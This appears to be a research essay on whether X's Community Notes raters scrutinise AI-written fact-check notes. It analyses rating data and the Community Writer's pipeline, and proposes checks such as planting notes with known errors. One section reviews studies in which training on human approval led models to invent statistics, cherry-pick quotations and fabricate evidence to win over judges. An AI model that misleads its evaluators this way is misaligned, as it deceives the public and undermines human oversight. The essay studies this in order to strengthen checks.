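Frequent ties don't by themselves show that raters barely distinguish one note from another. Most marks are "helpful", so ties would be common even if raters judged each note separately. If a rater marked 80% of machine-written notes and 70% of human-written ones helpful, rejected the rest, and judged each note independently, the two marks would still match 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Two notes on one post also tend to make the same correction, and a rater who thinks the post needs no correction has a good reason to reject both. Careless raters would produce many ties whatever the quality of the notes, but so would careful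 raters if the notes were about equally good.

These results measure approval, not accuracy, and cover only Li and Bakker's own writer. Li and Bakker refer readers to Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers* (2026) for a description of all the AI writers on the platform.

The same ambiguity affects a popular measure of efficiency. The R Street Institute calculates that each successful machine-written correction took 304 ratings and each successful human one took 908, and it treats the difference as a saving of raters' attention. In Miller and colleagues' data, a rating of one of the Community Writer's notes had a 29% chance of contributing to an approved note, compared with 17% for notes by X's top-ranked human writers. Either better notes on better-chosen posts or raters who had become easier to satisfy would produce these numbers.

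### What the tags show

Tags should be more informative, because they give raters' reasons, and 88.1% of the ratings in Li and Bakker's data have at least one. These are the rates for the tags that bear most on scrutiny, averaged over posts that had both kinds of note:

| Tag | Machine-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
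| Sources missing or unreliable | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Sources do not support note | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Incorrect information | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Post didn't need a note | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The first two rows are shares of the people who marked a note helpful or somewhat helpful. The other rows are shares of those who marked it not helpful or somewhat helpful.

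Raters praised the machine's sources more than the human writers', and the machine's sources were better by one measure. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets on their factual reporting. On a scale from 0 to 5, the machine's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' averaged 3.21. The machine cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and it cited posts on X in 4.2% of its notes, compared with 18.7% of human notes. The gap in quality is modest, and the grades cover 57.9% of the machine's links and 38.4% of the human writers'.

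Machine-written notes therefore did better on the two things a rater can judge from the note itself, its tone and the name of the cited website. There was no reliable difference on the two tags that usually require a look at the cited page or some knowledge of the subject. Critics were as likely to say the sources didn't support a machine-written note as a human one, and about as likely to call it incorrect.

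Careful raters would produce this pattern if the AI cited better outlets than human writers do but misreported them just as often. They would open the links, credit the good outlets, and find errors at the same rate in both kinds of note.

Raters who never opened a link could leave the same pattern. They would see "reuters.com" and tag the sources as good. If they disliked a correction, they might tag it "Incorrect information" to express disagreement. They would do this about equally often for both notes on a post, since the two usually make the same correction. Borenstein and colleagues recorded complaints about fact-checkers' links, which suggest that at least some raters use the tags to express an opinion of the outlet.

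Only an independent check of the notes could separate these explanations. If fact-checkers found that the AI had misreported its sources in 2% of its notes and human writers in 8% of theirs, careful critics should have used the "Sources do not support note" tag much more often on human notes. Equal tag rates would then suggest that critics weren't checking the sources. If both had misreported sources in 5% of their notes, careful critics should have used the tag equally often on each.

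Among raters who criticised a note, equal shares chose "Incorrect information" for machine-written and human-written notes. But fewer people criticised the machine-written notes, so raters called them incorrect in roughly 4% of all ratings, compared with roughly 6% for human-written notes.

X's form also limits the tags because a rater who marks a note helpful can't attach any of the unfavourable ones. If a rater opens the link and finds that the page doesn't quite support the note, but still thinks the public should see the note, they can record the problem only by lowering their rating to "somewhat helpful". Tags may therefore miss many of the small errors that careful raters notice.

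Li and Bakker also tested whether superficial features of the notes explained their ratings. The AI notes were longer than the human ones (36 words against 27) and harder to read, by about two and a half years of schooling on a standard readability formula. Length, readability and how positive or negative the wording was did not predict ratings, but abusive language lowered them slightly. Adjusting for all these features and the number of links reduced the AI notes' advantage only from 0.104 to 0.088. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that raters reward surface polish, although a readability formula can't measure whether a note sounds authoritative.

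Human-written notes with more links got better ratings, but extra links made almost no difference for machine-written notes. Raters might take several links as a sign that a person has done the work, but know that a program can add them effortlessly. Human writers may also add more links when they have a strong case, in which case raters would be responding to the strength of the case rather than the links.

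### What raters write when they can suggest changes

Raters can explain their objections in their own words on collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises. Writing an objection without reading the note is much harder than choosing a tag without reading it, so these comments are the clearest sign of scrutiny in the public data.

De and colleagues collected all 211,850 ratings and suggestions on collaborative notes up to 5 May 2026. About 10,600 of these, roughly one in twenty, were written suggestions. Two of the researchers developed categories by reading a sample of 100 suggestions, and GPT-5.5 sorted the rest. On a separate sample of 100, its labels closely matched theirs.

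| What the suggestion did | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Challenged a claim | 40.1% |
| Commented on Community Notes policy, usually whether the post needed a note | 21.4% |
| Added or requested context | 15.7% |
| Criticised the sources | 7.3% |
| Gave a personal or moral opinion | 6.7% |
| Objected to AI writing notes | 4.8% |
| Proposed changes to wording or format | 4.1% |

Nearly half the suggestions therefore disputed facts or sources. De and colleagues describe the largest group as challenges to claims in the post, but their definition and example both concern claims in the note. In the example, the rater says the full clip contradicts Grok's account of what a speaker meant, so the rater had evidently watched the clip or knew it well.

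Comments on sources vary more in what they imply about how carefully the rater looked. One rater objected that "None of the sources show the actual picture posted in the original post", which is hard to know without opening them. Another complained that the note relied on Wikipedia, which is obvious from the web address. De and colleagues didn't count the two types separately. Of all suggestions, 48.8% contained nothing verifiable, and only 1,373 included a link, about one for every eight posts with a collaborative note.

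These raters are also not typical. People who rated collaborative notes had made 936 ratings on average, compared with 252 for those who rated other notes, and 83.3% of them had earned the right to write notes themselves. Their viewpoints were also more polarised. The comments therefore come from some of the programme's most committed members, who may check far more than the average volunteer rating an ordinary note.

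Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the suggested wording changes, but only 1.2% of the personal opinions. In the 285 revisions discussed earlier, the helpfulness score rose by an estimated 0.085 more when a suggestion had challenged a claim, a large gain given that a note needs a score of 0.40 to be shown. But the estimate was almost the same for comments about policy (0.086) and wording changes (0.081), and smaller and statistically uncertain for criticisms of sources. Suggestions with links or other verifiable details did no better than those without.

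Factual challenges and well-evidenced suggestions don't stand out, as they should if raters were rewarding corrected facts in particular. Raters may prefer a revised note for several reasons, including accuracy. Part of the improvement may also be an artefact, because notes that start with unusually low scores tend to score closer to average the next time.

Suggestions from more active raters were associated with larger gains (0.037), and those from people at the extremes of the viewpoint scale with smaller ones (0.034 less). However, on posts where Grok produced at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who had rated the first version rated the second, and by the fifth version the figure had fallen to 21.7%. Raters who point out an error but don't return can't report whether the new version fixed it.

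### Does silence mean that people were satisfied?

Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had no human-written note, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note. An approved AI-written note appeared on 59% of posts with an approved note, and people had written nothing on about 71% of those posts (42 out of 59).

If the interpretation is right, contributors' silence is a kind of second endorsement, because they could have done better and saw no need to. But several other explanations fit the same figure.

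The simplest explanation is that nobody was going to write a note anyway. Li and Bakker tracked posts that their AI writer skipped, which allows a rough check. Human contributors never wrote a note on 61% of the posts it judged not to need one, or on 55% of those for which it lacked evidence. Humans therefore leave most flagged posts alone even when that AI writer hasn't written a note, although other AI writers did write notes on about a tenth of these posts.

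Of the posts where Li and Bakker's AI writer published a note, 49% had no human note. If people hold back from writing a note because they find the machine's helpful, they should do so more often when raters have approved it. By my calculation from Li and Bakker's figures, 102 of the 211 approved notes, or 48%, were on posts without a human note, which is no higher than the overall share. The test is imperfect because many of the human notes came first, so the machine's note could not have discouraged them. Posts that attract a lot of attention also tend to collect more ratings and more human notes, which could hide an effect.

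De and colleagues found that 76.5% of posts with a collaborative note had no other note, though raters approved very few collaborative notes. So people often didn't add their own note even when raters had not approved the collaborative one.

The way the Community Writer chooses posts also makes silence more likely. It takes many from the largest feed, where posts appear earliest, and uses a model to pick those where a note is likely to succeed. By June, it had proposed the first note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one. A contributor who might have written a note the next morning may find one already on display.

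Some of those who stayed silent may have disliked the AI's wording but not yet earned the right to write notes. Others may have moved on because a finished note saved them the research, which would be closer to deference than satisfaction.

X could measure how much human writing the AI notes displace by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts and counting the human notes that appear. This experiment would not show whether the people who wrote no note had checked anything.

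### Tests that the data would allow

The most direct test of raters would be to plant notes with known errors, but outsiders can't do that without exposing the public to falsehoods. The published data would allow several weaker tests.

Each record has a precise time and a lasting code for the rater, so a researcher can measure the time between each person's ratings. Suppose someone rates notes on four different posts at 9:00:00, 9:00:12, 9:00:25 and 9:00:41. They could hardly have read the articles cited in the last three notes in those 41 seconds. The share of ratings made within, say, 15 seconds of the same person's previous rating would give a rough minimum for how often raters skip the source. Researchers could also check whether these quick ratings are more common on AI-written notes than on human-written ones.

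Only short gaps between ratings are informative, since a ten-minute gap could mean careful reading or a break. Even a short gap may not mean carelessness, because the rater may have opened several links in separate tabs and submitted all the ratings at the end, read the article earlier that day, or already known the subject. One check can also cover several notes on the same post, so the test should compare ratings on different posts.

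**Ratings after a link dies.** If raters open links, a note's ratings should fall after the page it cites disappears, and more raters should tag its sources as missing or unreliable. Archived copies of web pages would help show when a page disappeared. A fair test would compare notes with dead links to similar notes whose links still worked, because Li and Bakker found that ratings of human-written notes drift downwards over time.

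The main problem is that most links break too late to affect the ratings that matter. In Li and Bakker's sample, the typical approved note reached that status within six to eight hours, and most ratings that affect the verdict come before then. Researchers would therefore need many notes to find enough whose links broke while people were still rating. A clear drop after the links broke would prove that some raters click, but not that they read. The absence of a drop could mean that nobody clicked or that the few late raters already knew the note.

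A researcher could start with the 89 approved health notes that Wu and colleagues found to misrepresent their sources, and compare their tags with those on approved notes that passed the same source check. If raters had opened the links, those who criticized the notes should have chosen "Sources do not support note" more often for the faulty ones. Humans wrote all 89 notes, so a researcher would have to find faulty AI-written notes and repeat the comparison with them.

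The false note on the Boston protest video, which CJR traced to an AI writer, would make a good case study. If the ratings are still in the public files, their timestamps would show whether raters had marked the note incorrect before news organisations did. Later ratings prove little, since raters could have learned the answer from the news.

Approved notes have few critics by definition, and only critics can use the unfavourable tags, so each note would have only a handful of those tags. The errors that people discover later are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. About a quarter of critics call even an ordinary note incorrect, so a false note would stand out only if a much larger share did.

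In Li and Bakker's paired ratings, the same person rated a human-written and an AI-written note on the same post, which removes most differences in leniency and politics. The useful pairs are the 29%, or about 6,400, in which the rater scored one note higher than the other. Fact-checkers could judge the accuracy of both notes in a sample of these pairs without knowing who wrote them, then count how often the rater had preferred the more accurate one. If raters did so 70% of the time when the less accurate note was human-written but 55% of the time when it was AI-written, errors in AI-written text would seem to be harder for them to catch.

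Raters can see which notes are machine-written because X labels them, so a preference for the human note could reflect dislike of AI. Raters may also have read the accurate note first and used it to judge the other, which they can't do when a post has only one note. Human and machine-written notes can't be compared this way on posts that have only machine-written notes.

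## Does writing notes to win ratings weaken the check?

AI writers also use past ratings in X's public files to decide which posts to cover, which drafts to submit and which notes to withdraw. This feedback should make notes more accurate if raters approve them because they have checked them, but if raters approve some notes for other reasons, AI writers will also learn to write notes that win approval for those reasons.

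Suppose raters generally prefer accurate notes but also like a confident tone. A program that repeats whatever won approval last time will pick up both preferences. Sounding confident is easier than being accurate, which requires finding a good source and reporting it correctly, and a breaking story may not have a good source yet. The program's notes may well become more confident faster than they become more accurate. Eventually nearly all of them sound confident, including the wrong ones, and raters who took the tone as a sign of quality approve more errors than before. This can happen without anyone intending it, and is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

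Writing notes to win ratings does harm only where the notes raters approve are not the accurate ones, as seems to have happened with the health notes they approved despite faulty sourcing.

### How the Community Writer uses ratings

Miller and colleagues describe a chain of models, most of them trained on Community Notes data. The first predicts whether a post will get an approved note, based on its content, its author's record and how users have engaged with it. In June 2026 it discarded about 83% of the posts in the largest feed. X trained it on whether earlier posts had received an approved note, so it may give low odds to posts on subjects where raters deadlock. For example, the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count would count as a post without an approved note, however accurate the notes on it were.

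Two language models then research each remaining post, and each writes up to three drafts. Grok 4.20 is a general model given a long prompt to write notes that are convincing, concise, objective and well sourced. CN Grok is a version of Grok that X trained further to write notes people find helpful. Either model can decline to write a note if it can't find good enough sources. Other parts of the system choose among the drafts, block some and withdraw notes that start badly.

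| Part | What it does | What it goes by |
|---|---|---|
| CN Grok | Researches posts and writes drafts | What people found helpful in the past |
| ClaimOpinion | Picks the best of each model's drafts | Predicted rating tags and verdicts |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Blocks drafts | Predicted approval |
| Recent Context Rejector | Blocks repeated mistakes | Which recent notes succeeded or failed with raters |
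| Screenshot Rejector | Blocks drafts on posts with pictures or video | Whether the cited pages match the post |
| Deletion model | Withdraws published notes | The first few ratings |

Of these, only the Screenshot Rejector is designed to test evidence. If a draft says that a video is old, the cited page has to contain exactly the same footage. A draft that fails the first comparison gets three more and must pass all of them. This is a sensible defence against errors like the one about the Boston protest video, but it doesn't apply to text-only posts, so it wouldn't check the swapped percentages in the Uttar Pradesh example if the post had no picture.

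The Helpfulness Rejector can search the web and open pages, so it may also catch a misread source. But X trained it to predict whether raters would approve a note, not to reject false notes that raters would like. The Community Writer also applies this filter more leniently to posts where more users have asked for a note.

Together, the filters stopped the Community Writer from submitting anything on 70% to 88% of the posts for which it drafted a note, depending on the feed. Even after this filtering, raters approve a note on only about one in ten of the remaining posts. The Community Writer is therefore far from having learned to win approval reliably, although some notes fail only because too few people rate them.

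### What happens when a writer selects for approval

An invented example shows how much depends on what raters respond to. Suppose an AI writer makes a cautious draft and a confident draft for each of 1,000 posts, then submits whichever kind it expects raters to approve more often. The cautious drafts contain only claims found in the source, and 95% are accurate. The confident drafts contain firmer conclusions, and 80% are accurate.

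If raters respond only to accuracy and not to tone, they might approve 20% of accurate notes and 4% of inaccurate ones. The cautious drafts would then get 192 approvals and the confident ones 168, so the writer would submit the cautious ones.

Now suppose a confident tone also impresses raters and makes errors harder to spot. They approve 30% of the accurate confident notes and 20% of the inaccurate ones, and approve cautious notes at the same rates as before. The confident drafts would get 280 approvals, so the writer submits those instead.

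| What raters respond to | Drafts submitted | Accurate notes approved | Inaccurate notes approved | Share of approved notes that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Cautious | 190 | 2 | 99% |
| Accuracy and tone | Confident | 240 | 40 | 86% |

The writer's approval rate rises from 19% to 28%, while errors rise from 1% to 14% of its approved notes. An operator who watched only the ratings would see an improvement. Under X's allowance formula, the writer's limit would also rise from 452 notes a day to the maximum of 500 if raters left all its other notes undecided.

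Part of the damage comes from worse drafts, and part from the fall in raters' discrimination from 5 to 1.5. If the confident drafts had been as accurate as the cautious ones, raters would have approved 285 accurate notes and 10 inaccurate ones, making 97% of approved notes accurate. Selecting for approval does much less harm when the additional trait raters like is unrelated to errors. For example, if raters preferred shorter notes, and those notes were as accurate and easy to check as longer ones, the writer could shorten its notes without weakening the check.

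### Experiments on training for approval

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score well with a second model, which has learned to imitate human judgements. The researchers used small models from 2023 and early 2024 on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice; in the other, it wrote computer programs. People then judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

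Training made people approve the models' answers more often but barely made the answers more correct. For questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, these are the results:

| Task | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
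| Reading, reward from judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rise in approval covers all the answers, while the other columns cover only the wrong ones. The judges tried just as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on its programs, but its wrong answers were harder to catch. The trained model invented more convincing statistics and chose quotations that seemed to support its answer. It also contradicted itself less often, and in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, self-contradiction was the clue that most often kept people from being misled by wrong explanations.

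These figures may be much too high. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found what they consider serious bugs in the code. According to the full critique on ICLR Blogposts, the scoring model in the reading task was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model being trained was given a passage cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When the critics supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

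The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. When they put the cuts back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the scores rose, so the original result may also depend on the older model. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges often lack the full evidence too. The critics accept that training on human approval can teach models to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens.

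The disputed flaw is the part most relevant to Community Notes, because a judge who sees an argument but not the passage is in the same position as a rater who reads a note without opening its source. If most raters do that, a model trained on their ratings can learn how a well-supported note sounds, but not whether a note has support. The corrected experiment, in which training made the model more accurate, is the closer comparison if most raters open the link.

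Later studies on other tasks found similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and the researchers trained each model on the messages the audience preferred. False or harmful content increased in 9 of 10 comparisons, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but the other's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the misrepresentation rate in the second model's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The researchers tested only those pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

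A study with many more participants supports the same conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the prompt raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

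Persuading someone of a political position is a different task from writing a note that people on both political sides find helpful. Raters may mark down a one-sided argument that would succeed in a private conversation. They can also check the note's link, though many may not.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a game based on 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, in which one AI model acted as prosecutor and another as juror. The prosecutor received a fixed list of the evidence, which made invented claims easier to count, and had three turns to argue for conviction. It was rewarded almost entirely for how much the juror's stated probability of conviction rose. With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, training the smaller of the two main models increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points,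 but also increased invented claims from about one per game to more than six.

The trained model invented evidence in nearly every game against the sceptical juror and in 73% of games against a neutral one. This may matter for Community Notes, where a note also has to win over raters inclined to reject it. Those raters may, however, be more likely than an AI juror to look for invented claims. The same AI model played the juror and counted the inventions, so neither result shows how people would react.

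Training also made the models worse at recognising claims they had made up when the researchers asked about them afterwards. If an AI writer uses the same model to write and check notes, as nathanpmyoung's early bot did, training that model on ratings might make its checks less effective.

### Can the same feedback make notes more accurate?

Li and colleagues argue that writing notes to win ratings can weaken the check. In their proposed method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, a model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would rate a draft and combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score. The AI writer would be trained to raise that score. To keep the notes from becoming uniform, they suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach, but that would not penalise a false claim that raters miss.

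The method can improve accuracy only if ratings track accuracy, and they do to some extent. In Wu and colleagues' study of health notes, approved notes passed the source check more often than rejected ones. A model trained to write notes more like the approved ones should therefore cite its sources more accurately on average. Li's team also suggests training models to verify their sources, which would not depend on raters noticing errors.

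Differences between subjects also give some reason to think that raters may have been responding to the quality of the evidence. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer's advantage with raters was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and small or statistically uncertain on posts about AI-generated content, which the writer had no special tools to detect. A smooth style should have helped about equally on every subject. The comparison was exploratory, though, and raters' attitudes to the subjects could also explain the differences. The writer was also not trained on ratings, although it used ClaimOpinion to screen its drafts.

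Raters also rejected a smaller share of its notes than of human notes (1.1% against 4.1%), and the gap remained among notes with at least 30 ratings (0.6% against 4.6%). Fewer errors would explain this, but so would a filter that removes the kinds of notes raters dislike. CJR found that raters approved some AI writers' notes much more often than others', so their ratings do distinguish between writers. Nobody has checked whether the writers they favour are also more accurate.

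Writers with poor records lose much of their reach. Miller and colleagues give the full rules:

- A writer may submit only five notes a day if raters turned down at least three of its last five notes that got a verdict.
- The limit falls to two a day if raters turned down at least eight of the last ten.
- A writer loses access to the larger feeds if its net approval rate falls below 5% or if raters turn down more than 10% of its notes.

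These rules should quickly restrain a bot that makes obvious mistakes, such as naming the wrong president. But when raters miss a bot's mistakes, every false note they approve raises its quota. An accurate bot may lose quota if it writes about divisive subjects. DiResta added health notes to her election bot partly for this reason.

Penalising errors directly worked better in the experiments. When Wen's team rewarded the model for correct answers instead of approval, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining instructions on acceptable tactics, a small amount of training on honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. Miller and colleagues mention no comparable penalty in CN Grok's training.

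X may already have the data for a direct test. When both Grok 4.20 and CN Grok produce a draft that passes every filter, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's. In June 2026 it could also submit Grok 4.20's on a random 10% of posts. Fact-checkers could compare the two notes on these posts without knowing which model wrote which. If CN Grok's notes won more approval but misreported their sources more often (say, in 6% of cases compared with 3%), training on ratings would probably have made the notes more convincing and less accurate. If they won more approval and contained fewer errors, that would be the first direct evidence from the platform for Li's argument. Miller and colleagues publish no such comparison, and the filters might hide part of any difference by removing the worst drafts from both models.

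## What would help raters check?

X's scoring rules already give some objections extra weight, and researchers have proposed tools that would make errors easier to find. Nobody appears to have tested those tools on X's own raters, so the evidence for them comes from experiments in which other people checked other texts.

### Rules that reward error-spotting

*COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a research dataset whose makers rebuilt X's scoring system from its public code, lists a separate diligence model that runs after the main scoring. The model gives extra weight to raters who reliably spot errors or bad sourcing. A poor diligence score can keep a note hidden even if its helpfulness score is high enough for it to be shown.

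Another rule uses the "Incorrect information" tag. According to the guide that Community Notes (2025) publishes with its code, a note faces a higher bar if the tag is "surprisingly popular" among raters who would rarely be expected to choose it, and a strong enough signal blocks the note. Suppose a note corrects a left-wing politician, and right-leaning raters almost never tag such notes as incorrect. If three of them do, their tags count for more than three from the politician's supporters would.

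Both rules pick up informative objections that an average would hide. But a rater still has to notice the error, and can attach these tags only after marking the note down. X also has no independent record of which notes were wrong, so a rater can look reliable only by agreeing with other raters. X doesn't appear to have published how many notes either rule has stopped, or how many of those were false.

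A model that reads only the text would be a poor substitute for these objections. *COMMUNITYNOTES* trained language models to predict raters' tags and scored them from 0 to 1, counting both false alarms and misses. The best model scored 0.79 at predicting whether raters would credit a note for addressing the claim, but 0.35 at predicting whether they would call it incorrect and 0.10 at predicting whether they would call its sources irrelevant. The last two tags were rare in the data, which explains part of the gap. ClaimOpinion, the model X uses to screen drafts, also learned from raters' tags and may have the same weakness.

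X has judged raters' general records by agreement too. An earlier version of its guide, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, gives the formula

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of a person's ratings that count towards the record, s is the number that matched the note's final verdict, and h is the number of extremely abusive notes the person marked helpful. A rating counts only if it came within 48 hours and before the note's first verdict, so nobody can earn a good record by copying. X left raters who scored below 0.66 out of its second round of scoring.

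A rater who matched the verdict 21 times out of 30 would score 0.70. If they then objected to three false notes that everyone else approved, their score would drop to 21/33, or 0.64, and X would stop counting their ratings in that round. Rating Impact, the score that Alimohammadi and colleagues studied, also penalizes raters for correctly objecting to notes that others approve.

The filter may not prevent many mistakes either. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and the pattern of errors was much the same with the filter switched off. An error meant showing an unhelpful note or hiding a helpful one, so the result is not direct evidence about false notes.

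### Ratings from people X invites at random

Most raters choose which notes to rate, and some rate a note because someone asked them to. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note on a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. Raters approved the note in about three hours. The account Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to mark it unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its approved status. Other raters may have contributed to the reversal, but the journal's researchers found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

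X has since added a check against coordinated rating. Community Notes announced that the check compares a note's score with the score from randomly sampled raters. If the random raters score a note significantly lower when it would otherwise be approved, their ratings can override those of the people who chose to rate it.

The check as announced examines only notes on the verge of approval, so it protects against campaigns to get a note approved. It would not have restored the note that the Kennedy campaign brought down. This gap matters because bringing a note down takes few people. In the simulation study *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, bad raters who made up 5% to 20% of the total could suppress the helpful notes they targeted.

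Inviting raters at random changes who rates but doesn't change how carefully they rate. An invited rater may know nothing about Indian factory statistics, while a self-selected rater may have chosen the note because they know the subject. If both groups approve any note that sounds neutral and cites Reuters, their scores will match and a false note that does both will pass.

X also gives late objectors some time. Under rules updated in March 2025, X waits at least 30 minutes before showing any note. If a model predicts that the note will soon lose its approval, the wait can last up to 180 minutes. The model uses raters' tags, sudden bursts of ratings, and how raters received other notes on the same post. X tuned it to extend the wait for no more than 60% of the notes that keep their approval.

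The harm from the delay seems modest. Wack and colleagues cite an estimate that notes attached within 12 hours of a post cut later reposts by about half, while those attached after 47 hours had very little effect. But the model predicts whether raters will change their minds, so it is not designed to delay a false note that raters continue to like.

Such a mistake could do more harm as X expands what AI writers can do and how early notes appear. X now lets the best-performing AI writers attach notes to pictures and videos, and those notes automatically appear on every post with matching media, sometimes thousands of them. It is also experimenting with showing some notes to a limited group of US users while ratings are still coming in. A stricter check would help most with notes on pictures and videos, because one error could appear on so many posts.

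### AI critics and the passage beside the note

Li and colleagues propose having one AI system argue against a note and another defend it. The first would check whether the note misrepresents its sources, search for counter-evidence and test its logic. Raters would then decide between the two arguments instead of evaluating the note from scratch. A simpler design would show the source passage that is supposed to support the note next to it, so raters wouldn't have to open the link.

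Si and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT's explanations and Wikipedia passages compared setups similar to both designs. In the table below, ChatGPT's verdict stands for the note, and each disagreement with it counts as an objection. As before, ten raters judge independently and three objections block a note. The raters start with 900 accurate drafts and 100 inaccurate ones.

| What raters see | Accurate notes approved | Inaccurate notes approved |
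|---|---|---|
| An explanation only | 780 | 26 |
| An explanation and source passages | 780 | 12 |
| Source passages only | 580 | 3 |
| Explanations for both sides | 420 | 2 |

Adding the passages to the explanation more than halves the number of inaccurate notes that get through, without blocking any accurate ones. The two-sided debate stops nearly every error but also blocks more than half of the accurate notes, because people often believe a good case against a true statement. Each row rests on only 16 participants. Real raters also share mistakes, so all four designs would let more errors through than the table shows.

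Debate has another drawback on partisan subjects. Raters approved none of the 51 accurate notes on the Los Angeles vote count, and an AI critic would have given an objection to anyone looking for a reason to reject them.

Li and colleagues concede that the helper could make the same errors as the AI writer. Something close to this has already happened. Grok repeated the false claim about the Boston protest video in some of its replies, so a rater who asked it for a second opinion could have got the same wrong answer. A critic from another company would make fewer of the same mistakes as the writer, but it would still search much of the same web. If no reliable report of an event exists yet, both sides of the debate may rely on the same unreliable one.

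Showing the passage carries less of this risk, because a simple program can confirm, without any judgement, that the quoted words appear on the cited page. In the Uttar Pradesh example, the rater would see 8.51% described as the state's share of factories, beside a note that gave it as the share of industrial value added.

A program that only matches words can't check whether the quotation is fair. If the AI writer picks the passage, it can leave out the next sentence, which may reverse the meaning. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained for approval chose quotations that only seemed to support its answer. X could reduce this danger by having a separate tool select the passage, though that tool could miss the relevant part of a long page. Neither arrangement would detect that a note cites a genuine report about the wrong flood.

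### Making raters commit first or open the link

X could ask raters whether a post is misleading and record their answer before showing them the note. This might stop them from adopting the note's conclusion.

Participants in the experiments by He and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues committed in this way before they talked to a chatbot, and its wrong answers still swayed them. Neither study included a group that had not committed first, so people might have deferred even more without that step. This design uses no AI helper that could share the writer's errors. But it does little to catch a misquoted source, because a rater may correctly decide that a post is false and then read a note that corrects it with the wrong number.

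The other option is to lock the rating buttons until the rater opens the source. That would address the problem directly, but volunteers can leave. Wack and colleagues point out that participants in an experiment have to judge every item, while Community Notes raters can skip notes that look like work. Raters can also assume that another experienced rater will do the checking. Some websites rank the most successful note writers, but nobody ranks raters, so a rater who spends ten minutes reading a drug trial gets no credit. Notes on the hardest posts already get fewer ratings than notes on the easiest.

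X could instead require three ratings from people who had opened the link, on top of the usual score. If 10% of raters open links, a note would need about 30 ratings on average, up from about ten now. If 30% do, ten would be enough. X could also invite specific raters to do the checking, which would be a good use of its random sample.

A click doesn't prove that someone read the page, and an organised group could learn to click. The rule would also hold back accurate notes whose sources are behind a paywall or in a language few raters read, unless X displayed a translated extract.

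### Planting notes with known errors

Judging any of these designs properly requires measuring how many errors raters catch. X could do this by showing raters some notes that it knows are wrong, counting the objections, and making sure those notes never reach the public.

For the cleanest test, X would take an accurate note, change one checkable detail, such as a date or a percentage, and show each rater one of the two versions. If 12% of raters objected to the accurate version and 20% to the altered one, a rater would be only 1.1 times as likely to approve the accurate version as the altered one. About 500 ratings of each version, spread over many notes, should be enough to tell those rates apart. That is a small demand on volunteers, since Li and Bakker's study of one AI writer covered 108,169 ratings.

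Planted notes could also train raters. Jones and colleagues' participants learned to resist a bad assistant only when they found out the correct answers afterwards. Raters on X currently learn what other raters thought, so telling them "the page gives a different figure" would be a new kind of feedback. Nobody has shown that what they learned would carry over to ordinary notes.

An AI model shouldn't invent all the errors in the test, because it would leave out the kinds of mistakes that models make but can't detect. Errors that fact-checkers have already found in real AI-written notes would be better.

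The test also has risks. The false note about the Boston protest spread as a screenshot before raters had finished rating it, and a planted note could spread the same way. X would have to tell each rater the truth immediately after the rating and plant notes only on dull subjects. Raters who knew about the programme would probably check more carefully, which would be welcome, but the test would then overstate how carefully they had checked before. Some might resent volunteering for a system that deliberately shows them falsehoods.

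### What professional fact-checkers would do

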